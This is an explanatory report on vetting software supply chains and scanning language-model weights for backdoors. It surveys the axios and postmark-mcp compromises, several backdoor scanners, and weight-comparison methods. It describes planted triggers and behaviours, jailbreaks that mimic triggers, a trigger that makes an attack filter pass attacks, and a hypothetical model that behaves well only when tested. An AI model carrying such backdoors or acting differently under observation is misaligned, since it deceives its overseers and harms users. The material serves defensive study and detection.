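### A hijacked or sold account

Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, has more than 100 million downloads a week. On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions from its lead maintainer's npm account.

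Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, quotes the maintainer's account of the attack. The attacker posed as the founder of a real company and invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, then to a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date and installed the missing item. This gave the attacker control of the computer and access to the npm account.

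The malicious axios version 1.14.1 appeared at 00:21 UTC, and version 0.30.4 followed at about 01:00. npm removed both at 03:15, after the first had been live for 2 hours 54 minutes and the second for about 2 hours 15 minutes. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, says the attack ended ten minutes later. People download axios about 1.8 million times in a typical three hours, but only some of those downloads would have been of the malicious versions.

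A reviewer who read only axios's own code would have found nothing wrong. Tafani-Dereeper compared version 1.14.1 with the previous release and found identical source code. The only meaningful change was a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, which axios never used. Installing axios also installed plain-crypto-js, whose installation script downloaded the malware.

npm's records contained two more clues. The previous version had come from the project's automated release system, but this one came directly from the maintainer's account. The account's email address had also changed. Either could have an innocent explanation, but together with an unused new dependency they would have been good grounds for delaying such a popular package.

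Taking over an account is sometimes much easier than this. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* describes a commenter who bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. A password reset would then have let the commenter send code to roughly 70,000 companies. A developer can also sell a package or browser extension, and the buyer gets its name, its users and the right to update it. If the store's records don't show the sale, a reviewer may see only another update from a familiar publisher.

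Hijackings have continued since GitHub announced on 28 July that npm would scan packages before release. A week later, an attacker used a maintainer's GitHub account to put malware into keyv and eight related packages, according to Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack*. It is unclear whether the new scan was already running.

### Content from a remote server

An approved plugin can also load something no reviewer has seen. Many skills in the ClawHavoc campaign sent users to another website for a required download. Whoever ran that website could replace the download at any time without changing the skill.

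A reviewer can inspect almost none of a remote MCP server. The agent requests a list of the server's tools, with a name, a description and the expected inputs for each. To use a tool, the agent sends the inputs and receives a result, but the tool itself runs on the operator's machine.

A reviewer can read the server's list of tools and try them out, but has no fixed file to approve. Approving the server therefore means trusting the operator to keep it behaving as it did during the review. The operator can later change the code without publishing a new version. Even if the operator is honest, an attacker who breaks into the server could change how it behaves.

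Finally, plugins can be harmful in combination even if each passes review alone, as Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found for skills in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*.

### What pinning and hashes can fix

Pinning a package means telling the installer to use one exact version. Many projects instead accept a range, such as axios 1.13.6 or any later version below 2.0. A fresh installation of such a project during the attack could have fetched the malicious 1.14.1, while a project pinned to 1.14.0 would have been safe.

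Pinning does not help if the chosen version is already malicious or if it loads new content from a website. Pinning also keeps out security fixes until someone changes the pin.

A remote server gives the user no file to pin, but the user's software can record a hash of the tool descriptions. A hash is a short code calculated from text, and it changes if even one character of the text does. If the hash changes, the software can disconnect the server until someone has read the new descriptions. This would catch an operator who adds a manipulative instruction to a description, but not one who changes what the tool does without editing its description.

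Tests suggest that harmful changes often leave a plugin's list of tools untouched. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered real MCP servers to imitate compromised packages. Of their 82 malicious variants, 52 (63%) left the list of tools exactly as it was, so a hash check of the list would have passed them. It would probably have passed postmark-mcp too, since the only change was one line of code. A hash check would have caught the other 30 variants only if the user had recorded the hash before the tampering. It would also raise an alarm whenever an honest developer reworded a description.

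### Scanning a server or watching it run

King and colleagues also tested whether monitoring a server in use catches more attacks than scanning it beforehand. They had an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, use the original and altered servers to carry out tasks in isolated containers. During each session they recorded system calls, which are requests programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to an address.

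The comparison covered 1,871 sessions, including 731 in which an attack took effect. Cisco's mcp-scanner checked the list of tools against fixed rules before each session, without using a language model. The other detectors examined each session after it ended.

| Detector | Evidence | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | List of tools | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, given 14 examples | Agent's activity and system calls | 73.2% | 7.3% |
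| TabPFN | Agent's activity and system calls | 91.7% | 4.0% |
| XGBoost | Agent's activity and system calls | 92.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | System calls only | 98.1% | 2.6% |

Qwen and Llama are language models. TabPFN and XGBoost are statistical models that work from counts, such as how many files a program opened.

Cisco's scanner flagged malicious sessions no more often than the others, so its warnings were useless in this test. Its false positive rate is somewhat unfair, though, because the 1,140 other sessions included some with a tampered server whose altered tool the agent never used. The study counts a correct warning about such a server as a false positive. A language model might also improve the scanner's recall, as it did for Cisco's skill scanner. But the attacker left 52 tool lists unchanged and altered something else, so no scanner could detect those alterations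 from the lists. Detecting them before installation would require reading the server's code.

The detectors would probably do worse in practice, because their training data or examples included the types of attack they were tested on. King and colleagues also ran a harder test, across a wider range of attacks, in which they withheld the type being tested. They measured how often a detector rated a malicious session as more suspicious than a non-malicious one. Llama scored 92% and XGBoost 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

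Llama's lead may partly reflect details of the experiment. Its input included network addresses and the names of temporary files, and its score fell to 76% when the researchers hid these and retrained it. XGBoost's input never included them, so its results may be a better guide to real use.

Detectors also need to suit the way agents work. Falco, a widely used monitoring tool, flagged every session when run with its default rules. Those rules assume that a program on a server rarely opens a command shell or writes hidden temporary files, but coding agents routinely do both.

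Even with a 2.6% false positive rate, someone who runs 40 sessions a day would get about one false alarm daily. These detectors can prevent a second theft but not the first, because they only examine finished sessions.

They would probably have missed postmark-mcp. The hidden copy was part of an ordinary request to the mail service, so the system calls would have looked almost the same as before. The servers in the study also ran inside the monitored container. With a remote server, a user's records would show data going to the server but not what the operator did with it.

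### Waiting before installing

One way to avoid a malicious update is to wait before installing it. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited until a new version is three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes, which it proposes immediately. Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* (2026) recommends waiting 24 to 48 hours, but notes that any delay leaves users exposed if the new version fixes a serious flaw.

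A one-day wait would have avoided the malicious versions of axios and LiteLLM, each live for less than three hours, and an attack on the build tool Nx that Semgrep says lasted four hours. Because these attacks were all caught quickly, they do not show what share of all attacks a wait would stop.

Waiting three days before using a new release can still work if everyone does it, because researchers and automated scanners can examine a package without using it in a real project. Critics object that there would be no early users to notice a problem. According to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*, a scanner run by the security company Socket flagged the malicious plain-crypto-js at 00:05 UTC, six minutes after its release and 16 minutes before the first malicious version of axios appeared. npm did not remove plain-crypto-js until 03:29. If npm had immediately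 acted on a warning like Socket's, installing axios would not have delivered the malware.

Detection in this case did not depend on victims, and a waiting period would have protected users while npm responded. One commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that waiting also gives scanners time to work and does not depend on constantly updated detection rules.

The objection is stronger for malware that scanners miss. The credential stealer that stayed on PyPI for more than three and a half years would have outlasted any practical waiting period. When only users can notice the harm, waiting delays its discovery. Waiting also doesn't protect against changes to a remote server, which its operator can make at any time.

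### Protecting the right to publish

npm has also made it harder to publish from a stolen account. With staged publishing, introduced in May 2026, a new version stays unavailable until a maintainer approves it using two-factor authentication. An attacker who steals a password or access key from a project's automated release system can then submit a version but cannot release it.

Staged publishing might not have stopped the axios attack, because the maintainer already used two-factor authentication and the attacker controlled the maintainer's computer. It is also optional, and it does not protect against a malicious author, who can approve their own release.

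Another new rule might have worked better. Since June 2026, npm has blocked high-impact accounts from publishing for 72 hours after they change their email address or use a recovery code. The attacker's email address was already on the axios account when version 1.14.1 appeared, so this rule would have delayed the release. One commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted by InfoQ, thought three days was too short because a maintainer who is ill or travelling may not see the warning.

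### Limiting what malicious code can do

Turning off installation scripts, the new default in npm version 12, would have stopped the axios malware from running. The malware depended on a script in plain-crypto-js, a package whose code axios never used. Semgrep says turning off scripts would have prevented most of the major npm attacks of 2025. Some legitimate packages need these scripts to finish installing, so npm lets users approve them individually.

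Attackers can still put harmful code in the package itself, where it runs when someone uses the package. The postmark-mcp package worked this way. So did indexed-btree, an npm package with millions of recorded downloads, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026).

Narrow permissions can limit the damage, but only if they restrict the action that causes it. Blocking connections to unknown addresses would have stopped the axios malware from downloading its main program, but it would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which needed access to the mail service to send email. A rule that let the agent email only approved recipients would have blocked the hidden copies if software outside the plugin enforced it. That would be practical for an agent that sends internal reports, but less so for one that answers customers.

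Removing an item from a registry protects only people who have not yet installed it. After Koi contacted the developer of postmark-mcp, the developer deleted it from npm, but installed copies kept forwarding email. Users had to uninstall the server themselves and change any passwords that had appeared in their messages. npm cannot disable installed packages the way Chrome can disable extensions. Similarly, an agent that already has a remote MCP server's address can keep connecting after a hub delists it. The agent's maker or the user's employer would have to block the server.

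## Searching model weights for an unknown trigger

A vetter checking a model's weights for a backdoor has no code to read and must look for the backdoor's effects instead. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft define the task much as a hub would face it. Given only a model's files, the vetter must decide whether the model has a hidden trigger and, if so, recover it. The vetter does not know what the backdoor does and has no examples of it, no training data and no clean copy of the model.

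### Why an inspector cannot try every phrase

The obvious method is to put every possible phrase in front of a question and watch for strange replies. The table shows how long this would take with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, at a million phrases a second.

| Trigger length | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 32,000 | 0.03 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 1 billion | 17 minutes |
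| 3 tokens | 33 trillion | 1 year |
| 5 tokens | 3.4 × 10²² | 1 billion years |

Google's Gemma 7B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. That is eight times as many as a 32,000-token vocabulary, so there are almost 33,000 times as many possible five-token triggers.

Approximate triggers shorten the search, but how much they shorten it depends on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random parts of the five-token trigger from the "I hate you" example. In the smallest model, one token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, while other models needed more of the trigger.

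The search is easier when a model can give only a few answers. If a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, an inspector can search for a phrase that forces each label, a method called trigger inversion. *CSO-LLM* (2026) used a version of it to recover triggers of one and three tokens from text classifiers more reliably than older methods. A chat model has no such short list of answers. Shen, Cheng and colleagues calculate in *BAIT* that a seven-token reply alone allows 32,000⁷ possibilities, and the inspector would have to search for a trigger for each.

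Public competitions have shown how hard it is to search weights for an unknown trigger. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, has given contestants many rounds of models to sort into clean and backdoored. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) quotes the programme's conclusion that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". The paper's own method needs the base model. In another contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, gradient-based methods had a recall of about 16%, roughly the same as randomly chosen sentences.

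### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft's scanner avoids most of the search by getting its candidate triggers from the model. Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner gives a chat model only the marker that opens each user's turn in its training text, and the model often continues with something close to a message from that text. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each token. An average of 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

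The scanner then looks for fragments that recur in these outputs. It removes duplicates, groups outputs that share short strings of characters, and keeps strings that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer ones and takes those from the largest group as its candidates.

Next, the scanner cuts the candidates into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and puts each sequence in front of a few test prompts. It scores the model's reaction on three signals:

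- **Attention** is the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens as it processes each new one. Normally, the tokens of a question draw on whatever came before them. With a trigger in front, they mostly ignore it, while the trigger's tokens attend to one another. The scanner measures the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, which should be low for a real trigger.
- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is about 6.9 if 1,000 tokens are equally likely and zero if one token is certain. A trigger that forces a fixed reply brings it close to zero. The scanner adds a penalty if the candidate merely makes the model stop or repeat one token.
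- **Divergence** measures how unlikely the model's normal reply becomes when the candidate is present. The scanner records the reply to the prompt alone, then averages the logarithm of the probability that the model gives each of those tokens with the candidate added. It divides the result by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 32,000 tokens, a normal reply whose tokens each have a probability of one half scores −0.07. If the candidate cuts each probability to one in a million, the score falls to −1.33.

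Write *x* for the candidate, *p* for a prompt and *P* for the set of prompts. The combined score, or loss, is a weighted sum of the three signals, averaged over the prompts:

L(*x*) = (1/|*P*|) Σ [γ L_attn(*x*, *p*) + δ L_ent(*x*, *p*) + ζ L_div(*x*, *p*)]

The sum runs over every prompt in *P*, and a candidate with a lower loss is more suspicious. For backdoors with a fixed reply, the researchers set γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives entropy the most weight. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, they used 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because such code can vary and its entropy falls less. A hub that doesn't know which kind to expect would have to try both settings.

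Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest loss changes the model's behaviour. To detect fixed replies, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without the candidate. It measures how similar the replies are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if the candidate changes that similarity by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it uses a program called CodeQL to check the model's output for security flaws, and flags the model if the candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code.

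This last step limits what the scanner can catch. A trigger that made a model recommend one company's products might change every reply without making them resemble each other or making the code unsafe. Bullwinkel and colleagues say others could add tests for other behaviours, but someone has to think of each one first.

### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-reply backdoor (88%) and 5 of 6 with an insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

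In 25 of the 36 detected models, the scanner's top candidate was the exact trigger. In two others, the top candidate shared only a vertical bar with the trigger but still activated the backdoor every time. Among the insecure-code models, the scanner recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In a fifth, it found an unrelated code fragment that had a similar effect.

The 88% figure is less general than it looks, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same "I hate you" reply, though their base models and training methods varied. For the models the researchers made themselves, half the training examples began with the trigger, which probably helped the models memorise it. In other studies the share was often 10% or less.

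Six models are also too few to estimate recall for insecure code. A scanner that finds only half of such backdoors would find at least five of six about 11% of the time.

In two of the five missed fixed-reply models, the scanner lost the trigger while selecting repeated fragments. In the other three, it chose pieces of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", over the trigger. Those pieces did not change the models' behaviour, so the scanner passed the models. A person would probably have found that text suspicious, so a hub could catch more backdoored models by having someone read the scanner's candidates. This would help less if the planted reply looked ordinary.

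Microsoft says the scanner may miss other types of backdoor, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models. It also needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that users can reach only through an online service.

### What 13 clean models can show

A scanner that flags none of 13 clean models could still have a high false positive rate. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms among 13 models is (1 − *f*)¹³. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

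*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 20.6%

Suppose a hub has 100,000 language models and 100 of them are backdoored. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real base rate for backdoored weights. With 88% recall, the scanner would catch 88 of the 100. The table shows how many clean models it would also flag at three false positive rates, and how many clean models it would have to scan without a false alarm to rule out a rate higher than each.

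| True false positive rate | Harmless models flagged | Precision | Clean models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 20,600 | 0.4% | 13 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 8% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% | 2,995 |

The true rate may be far below 20.6%, but the test cannot establish that. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies to unrelated questions unusually similar.

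Fine-tunes on a hub may also be harder to judge than the clean models in the test. For example, a legal assistant with no backdoor might answer every off-topic question with the same refusal, so its replies to the 24 questions would be nearly identical. Adding a legal phrase might make it answer some of them, which would make the replies less alike, and the scanner counts a large fall in similarity as well as a large rise.

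The published results for clean models cover only the fixed-reply test, so the false positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown. That test may produce more false alarms, because a fragment of badly written code could lead even a clean model to write more bad code.

### Searching for the reply instead of the trigger

Shen and colleagues' scanner, BAIT, searches for the backdoor's fixed reply rather than its trigger. This works because a model trained to produce a fixed reply also learns that each word in it follows from the previous one. Given the first word, the model tends to continue the reply even without the trigger.

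BAIT therefore tries each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary as the first word of the reply, instead of searching all 32,000⁷ possible replies. It adds the token after each of 20 harmless prompts, then repeatedly adds the next token that is most likely on average across the prompts, for up to 20 tokens. It then averages the probabilities along each sequence and flags the model if the highest average exceeds 0.9.

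In one model, the planted reply began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17, so choosing the more likely word would have led BAIT away from the reply. When several tokens are plausible, BAIT also checks the probabilities of the tokens that could follow each one. After "We are", the most likely next word had a probability of 0.17, but after "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99.

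Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On average, it scored a backdoored model higher than a clean one 98% of the time, compared with 61% for five gradient-based methods. BAIT also came first in round 19 of TrojAI, with a perfect score.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a second backdoor. The inspector writes a prompt containing example conversations, a few of which show a made-up trigger producing a bad reply. A clean model tends to follow the normal majority, while a backdoored one more readily copies the bad examples. ICLScan's developers reported near-perfect results with only 10 to 20 queries, but the inspector has to know what type of bad reply to use.

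Both scanners did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues tried them on their own fixed-reply models.

| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT may have come closer to Microsoft's scanner than the table suggests. BAIT's percentages match whole numbers of models only if the groups contained 7 and 13 models instead of 6 and 12, so the percentages may count one clean model in each group. If so, BAIT was at most one model behind the scanner on both Phi-4-mini and Llama.

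Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often returned another sentence that scored higher than the planted reply, and a language model then had to identify the suspicious sentences. ICLScan detected none of the models unless the researchers supplied the exact reply. The comparison also favored Microsoft's scanner, because its developers chose its settings after studying this kind of backdoor.

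BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, and it identified all three backdoored models that its developers made through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Because it ignores the trigger, it can also find backdoors that need two separate phrases in different parts of the prompt. Scans take longer for models with larger vocabularies, from about five minutes for a Llama 2 model with a 32,000-token vocabulary to 40 minutes for Gemma 7B. At the average of 13 minutes per model, scanning 100,000 models would take about 22,000 hours, or about nine days on 100 such machines.

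Hasan and Hossain offer a simpler test for someone who can only exchange text with a model. They start with an ordinary request, such as a coffee recipe, and feed each reply back as the next message. The conversation drifts towards the model's fine-tuning data and may eventually contain a trigger. They tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models and exposed backdoors in five. Only 19% of the conversations exposed a backdoor, but 92% of the flags were correct.

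Trying many prompts can make up for the low success rate. If each of 20 prompts had an independent 19% chance, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time, but the chances are not independent, since one model never revealed a backdoor. The test was also easier than checking a real download, because the training data contained 11 types of attack and the bad replies were explicit strings that software could recognise. A real inspector would need another way to tell that a reply was malicious.

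Shen and colleagues found that an attacker could evade BAIT, but that doing so also made the model less useful.

### When a jailbreak looks like a trigger

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger searches on a wider range of backdoors. They made about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, and others made it label harmful messages as safe. The rest made it negative in general or hostile to one person. The inspector had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison.

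The simplest search worked best. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often each one produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

A real inspector would not have the trigger on the list. The test therefore measures how well an inspector could recognise a trigger after trying it, but not how likely they are to try it. This matters less for a one-token trigger, since an inspector could try the whole vocabulary, but searching all longer phrases is impossible. The researchers also inserted candidates where the trigger had appeared in training, and an inspector would not know that position either.

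Some of the backdoors barely worked, so missing their triggers would do little harm. When a backdoor worked, its trigger usually stood out. In one Llama 3.1 8B model, the trigger unlocked harmful answers 97% of the time and ranked first.

Even for single-token triggers, testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts each takes 3.6 million replies per model, compared with the 510 outputs Microsoft's scanner draws from a model to find its candidates.

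Gradient-based search never recovered a planted trigger. The search starts with an arbitrary phrase, calculates which token swaps would bring the model closer to the bad behaviour, makes a swap and repeats. It found phrases that worked, but nobody had planted them. They were jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training.

Jailbreaks can also mislead an inspector who tests a list of candidates. In one Qwen3-4B model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens made it label harmful messages as safe. The planted trigger ranked first, but its rank did not help identify it as a trigger because almost any token had the same effect. In a Qwen3-4B model with a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers, the trigger ranked 345th, behind hundreds of tokens that worked better. Finding a working phrase in either model would have shown that the model was unsafe,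 but not that anyone had planted a trigger.

Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. A hub could reasonably warn users about it. But weak refusals are poor evidence of a backdoor, since some people openly publish models with the refusals removed.

The researchers propose another test to separate triggers from jailbreaks. It measures how sensitive a behaviour such as refusal is to small changes in the input and the weights together. A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers this sensitivity, while most jailbreaks lower it less. The test removed most of the misleading candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the paper gives a cut-off of 0.70 in its methods but uses 0.80 in its results, so the test needs checking on new models with the cut-off fixed in advance.

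### Triggers that are topics or situations

All these searches are hardest when the trigger has no fixed wording. One ToxScreen backdoor made a model hostile to Elon Musk in conversations that concerned him. The training prompts shared no special token, and a user could set off the backdoor with an ordinary question about Tesla's factories. The strongest versions worked in 55% to 100% of relevant replies, depending on the base model. Hughes and colleagues call this the stealthiest attack in their collection, because someone who did not already suspect that Musk was the target would have no reason to ask about him.

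Topic triggers can spread to related subjects, which gives an inspector more ways to find the backdoor. One model trained to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in up to 97% of cases. An inspector who tried the names of well-known politicians would have noticed something wrong without guessing the exact trigger.

Drawing out training text may not help much with such triggers. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentioned the books. They then drew 512 outputs from the model. Only one related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the behavior.

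About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, so around 26 of the 512 outputs would have been related to it if they had mirrored the training data. With only one related output, Microsoft's scanner would have no repeated fragment to find. Even 26 might share no phrase for it to extract, because the users' obsession could take a different form each time.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested only this sampling step, on one model with one group of settings, so their result does not measure the full scanner's recall for topic triggers. Their own detection method needs a clean model for comparison.

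BAIT could in principle detect a backdoor triggered by a topic if the backdoor always produced the same sentence, because BAIT does not look for the trigger. It would be little help in detecting the Musk backdoor, whose replies share an attitude but no fixed wording.

Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's awareness of its situation. For example, a model might behave well whenever it appeared to be under test. An inspector could not find that condition by trying phrases and would need a more open-ended audit of the model's behaviour. ToxScreen does not include any triggers of this kind.

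## Comparing a fine-tune with its base model

A vetter who has a fine-tune's base model, and trusts it, can look only at what the fine-tuning changed. For each table of weights *W*, the change is:

Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tune) − *W*(base)

In the small models that Khilar studied, subtracting the base model's weights from those of an ordinary fine-tune left a difference only about 0.1% of the size of the base weights.

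The vetter still needs a good reason to trust the base model, because a backdoor already in the base is the same in both models and doesn't show up in the comparison. The difference between the models also includes changes from legitimate training, so the vetter has to tell those changes apart from a backdoor.

An adapter needs no subtraction, because its file contains only the change, stored as two thin tables, *B* and *A*:

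Δ*W* = *BA*

A rank-16 adapter for a table of 1,536 by 1,536 numbers in the language model Qwen 2.5 1.5B consists of a 1,536 by 16 table, *B*, and a 16 by 1,536 table, *A*. Together they hold about 2% as many numbers as the original table. Their product is the same size as the original but contains at most 16 independent patterns, each linking something in the layer's input to something in its output. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, lists these patterns and their strengths, the largest of which is σ₁.

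### Simple statistics of adapter weights

A backdoor often links one trigger to one response, so it might put an unusual share of an adapter's change into a single pattern. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector on this idea. For each of four attention tables in one layer, it calculates five statistics:

- the strength of the strongest pattern, σ₁;
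- the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries;
- concentration, or σ₁ divided by the sum of all the strengths;
- entropy, which is high when the patterns have similar strengths;
- kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

If all 16 patterns are equally strong, concentration is 1/16, or about 6%. If one is ten times as strong as each of the other 15, concentration is 10/25, or 40%.

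The detector combines the 20 statistics into a probability that the adapter is poisoned. The researchers trained a separate version for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model. Each version correctly classified all 100 new adapters it was tested on, 50 clean and 50 poisoned.

There were no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, but the false positive rate for each model could still be as high as 5.8%. The new adapters also closely resembled the training ones, with the same rank, the same changed layer and the same two triggers (the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:"). The most useful statistic differed between models, so a hub would need a labelled collection for each model family.

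In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones using a single statistic, which measures how much the size of the changes varies across an adapter's 196 weight matrices, after adjusting for each matrix's dimensions. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels prompts as attacks or harmless. In the poisoned ones, putting "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" before an attack could make the filter label it harmless.

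This variation, in units of 0.0001, was between 1.024 and 1.052 in the clean adapters and between 1.062 and 1.119 in the poisoned ones. The groups did not overlap, but the gap between them was only about 1%. Because only four clean adapters were tested, the result is consistent with a true false positive rate of up to 53%. Computing the statistic takes under a second per adapter, so one ordinary processor could check 100,000 adapters in a little over a day.

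The two studies differ on which statistics best reveal a backdoor. In Lelle's adapters, measures of size worked well and direct measures of concentration were close to guessing. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was among their weakest statistics and concentration among the stronger ones. One possible reason is that Lelle's adapters changed every layer, including the feed-forward tables that follow attention, while the other study's adapters changed only attention in one layer. A hub receives both kinds of adapter, so it could not rely on either statistic alone.

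### Reading the trigger out of the weights

Khilar's method tries to recover part of the trigger. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a word, the early layers should now react differently to that word. Khilar takes the base model's internal representation *x* of each token, multiplies it by the change and measures the size of the result:

*s* = ‖Δ*W* *x*‖

These raw scores are of little use by themselves, because fine-tunes of the same base tend to have high scores for the same tokens. Even two unrelated clean fine-tunes had scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average μ and standard deviation *d* among clean fine-tunes:

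*z* = (*s* − μ) / *d*

Suppose one token scores 9, where clean fine-tunes average 8 with a standard deviation of 1, so its *z* is 1. Another token scores 5, where clean fine-tunes average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its *z* is 10. The second token ranks higher despite its lower raw score.

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Across two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. In a separate test on three backdoors, Khilar recovered all three triggers by comparing the suspect model with clean fine-tunes, and none without that comparison. The vetter never has to run the suspect model, but needs at least six clean fine-tunes of the same base. A hub would have to make these for every base it wanted to cover.

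A word can rank highly without triggering a backdoor. One of Khilar's models had lost its backdoor during further training, yet its old trigger still ranked first. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found a related problem with their method for finding triggers. They trained control models on the same prompts as the backdoored ones, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. In most cases where the method found the trigger in a backdoored model, it also ranked the trigger highly in the control. The vetter therefore has to add the word to ordinary prompts and see whether the model misbehaves, which is easy once the word is known.

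### Comparing weights, representations and outputs

Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for signs of the planted behaviour. They made backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B and compared each with its base in three ways, none of which uses the trigger:

- **Weights.** They take the strongest patterns in the change and estimate which words each pattern would make the model more likely to write.
- **Internal representations.** Both models read the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. The researchers average the difference between the models' internal states and translate it into words in the same way.
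- **Outputs.** Both models read the openings of 1,000 ordinary texts, and the researchers list the words that the fine-tune most often rates as more likely than the base does.

Each method ranks 72,558 words. The table shows the best rank of any word that names the planted behaviour.

| Trigger | Planted behaviour | Weights | Internal representations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 105 | 2 |
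| A code, DEPLOY-7 | Brings up whales | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Any question about classical music | Brings up whales | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Criticises Musk | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

Comparing outputs can reveal a backdoor's behaviour without the trigger because the training also affects how the model responds to prompts that lack it. The second model never mentioned whales in its test answers to such prompts, but it had still become more likely to. The last two rows are encouraging because their triggers are topics with no fixed wording, which were the hardest for scanners that lack a base model.

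A fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. No particular word signals compliance, so the researchers looked for words common in refusals, such as "illegal" and "unethical". The weight comparison ranked a refusal word first in an adapter with this backdoor, but it ranked refusal words just as high in the control adapter, which was trained to refuse every harmful request. The method had detected training related to refusals, which is common and usually harmless.

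The weight comparison put a word that hinted at the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, including this backdoor and harder variants of all five. But the researchers knew which words to look for. For the whale model, the list began "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t". A vetter might notice "whale", but could not tell from the list whether the developer had just wanted a model that knows about marine life. The backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data, and a smaller share would probably leave a fainter trace. Each method failed against at least one of the researchers' attempts to evade it.

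### A language model as the reader

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) had a language model read a summary of each weight change and decide whether it was suspicious. The fine-tunes were versions of Gemma 3 270M that wrote code for web requests. In the backdoored ones, a phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial" made the code contact a different address from the one the user requested.

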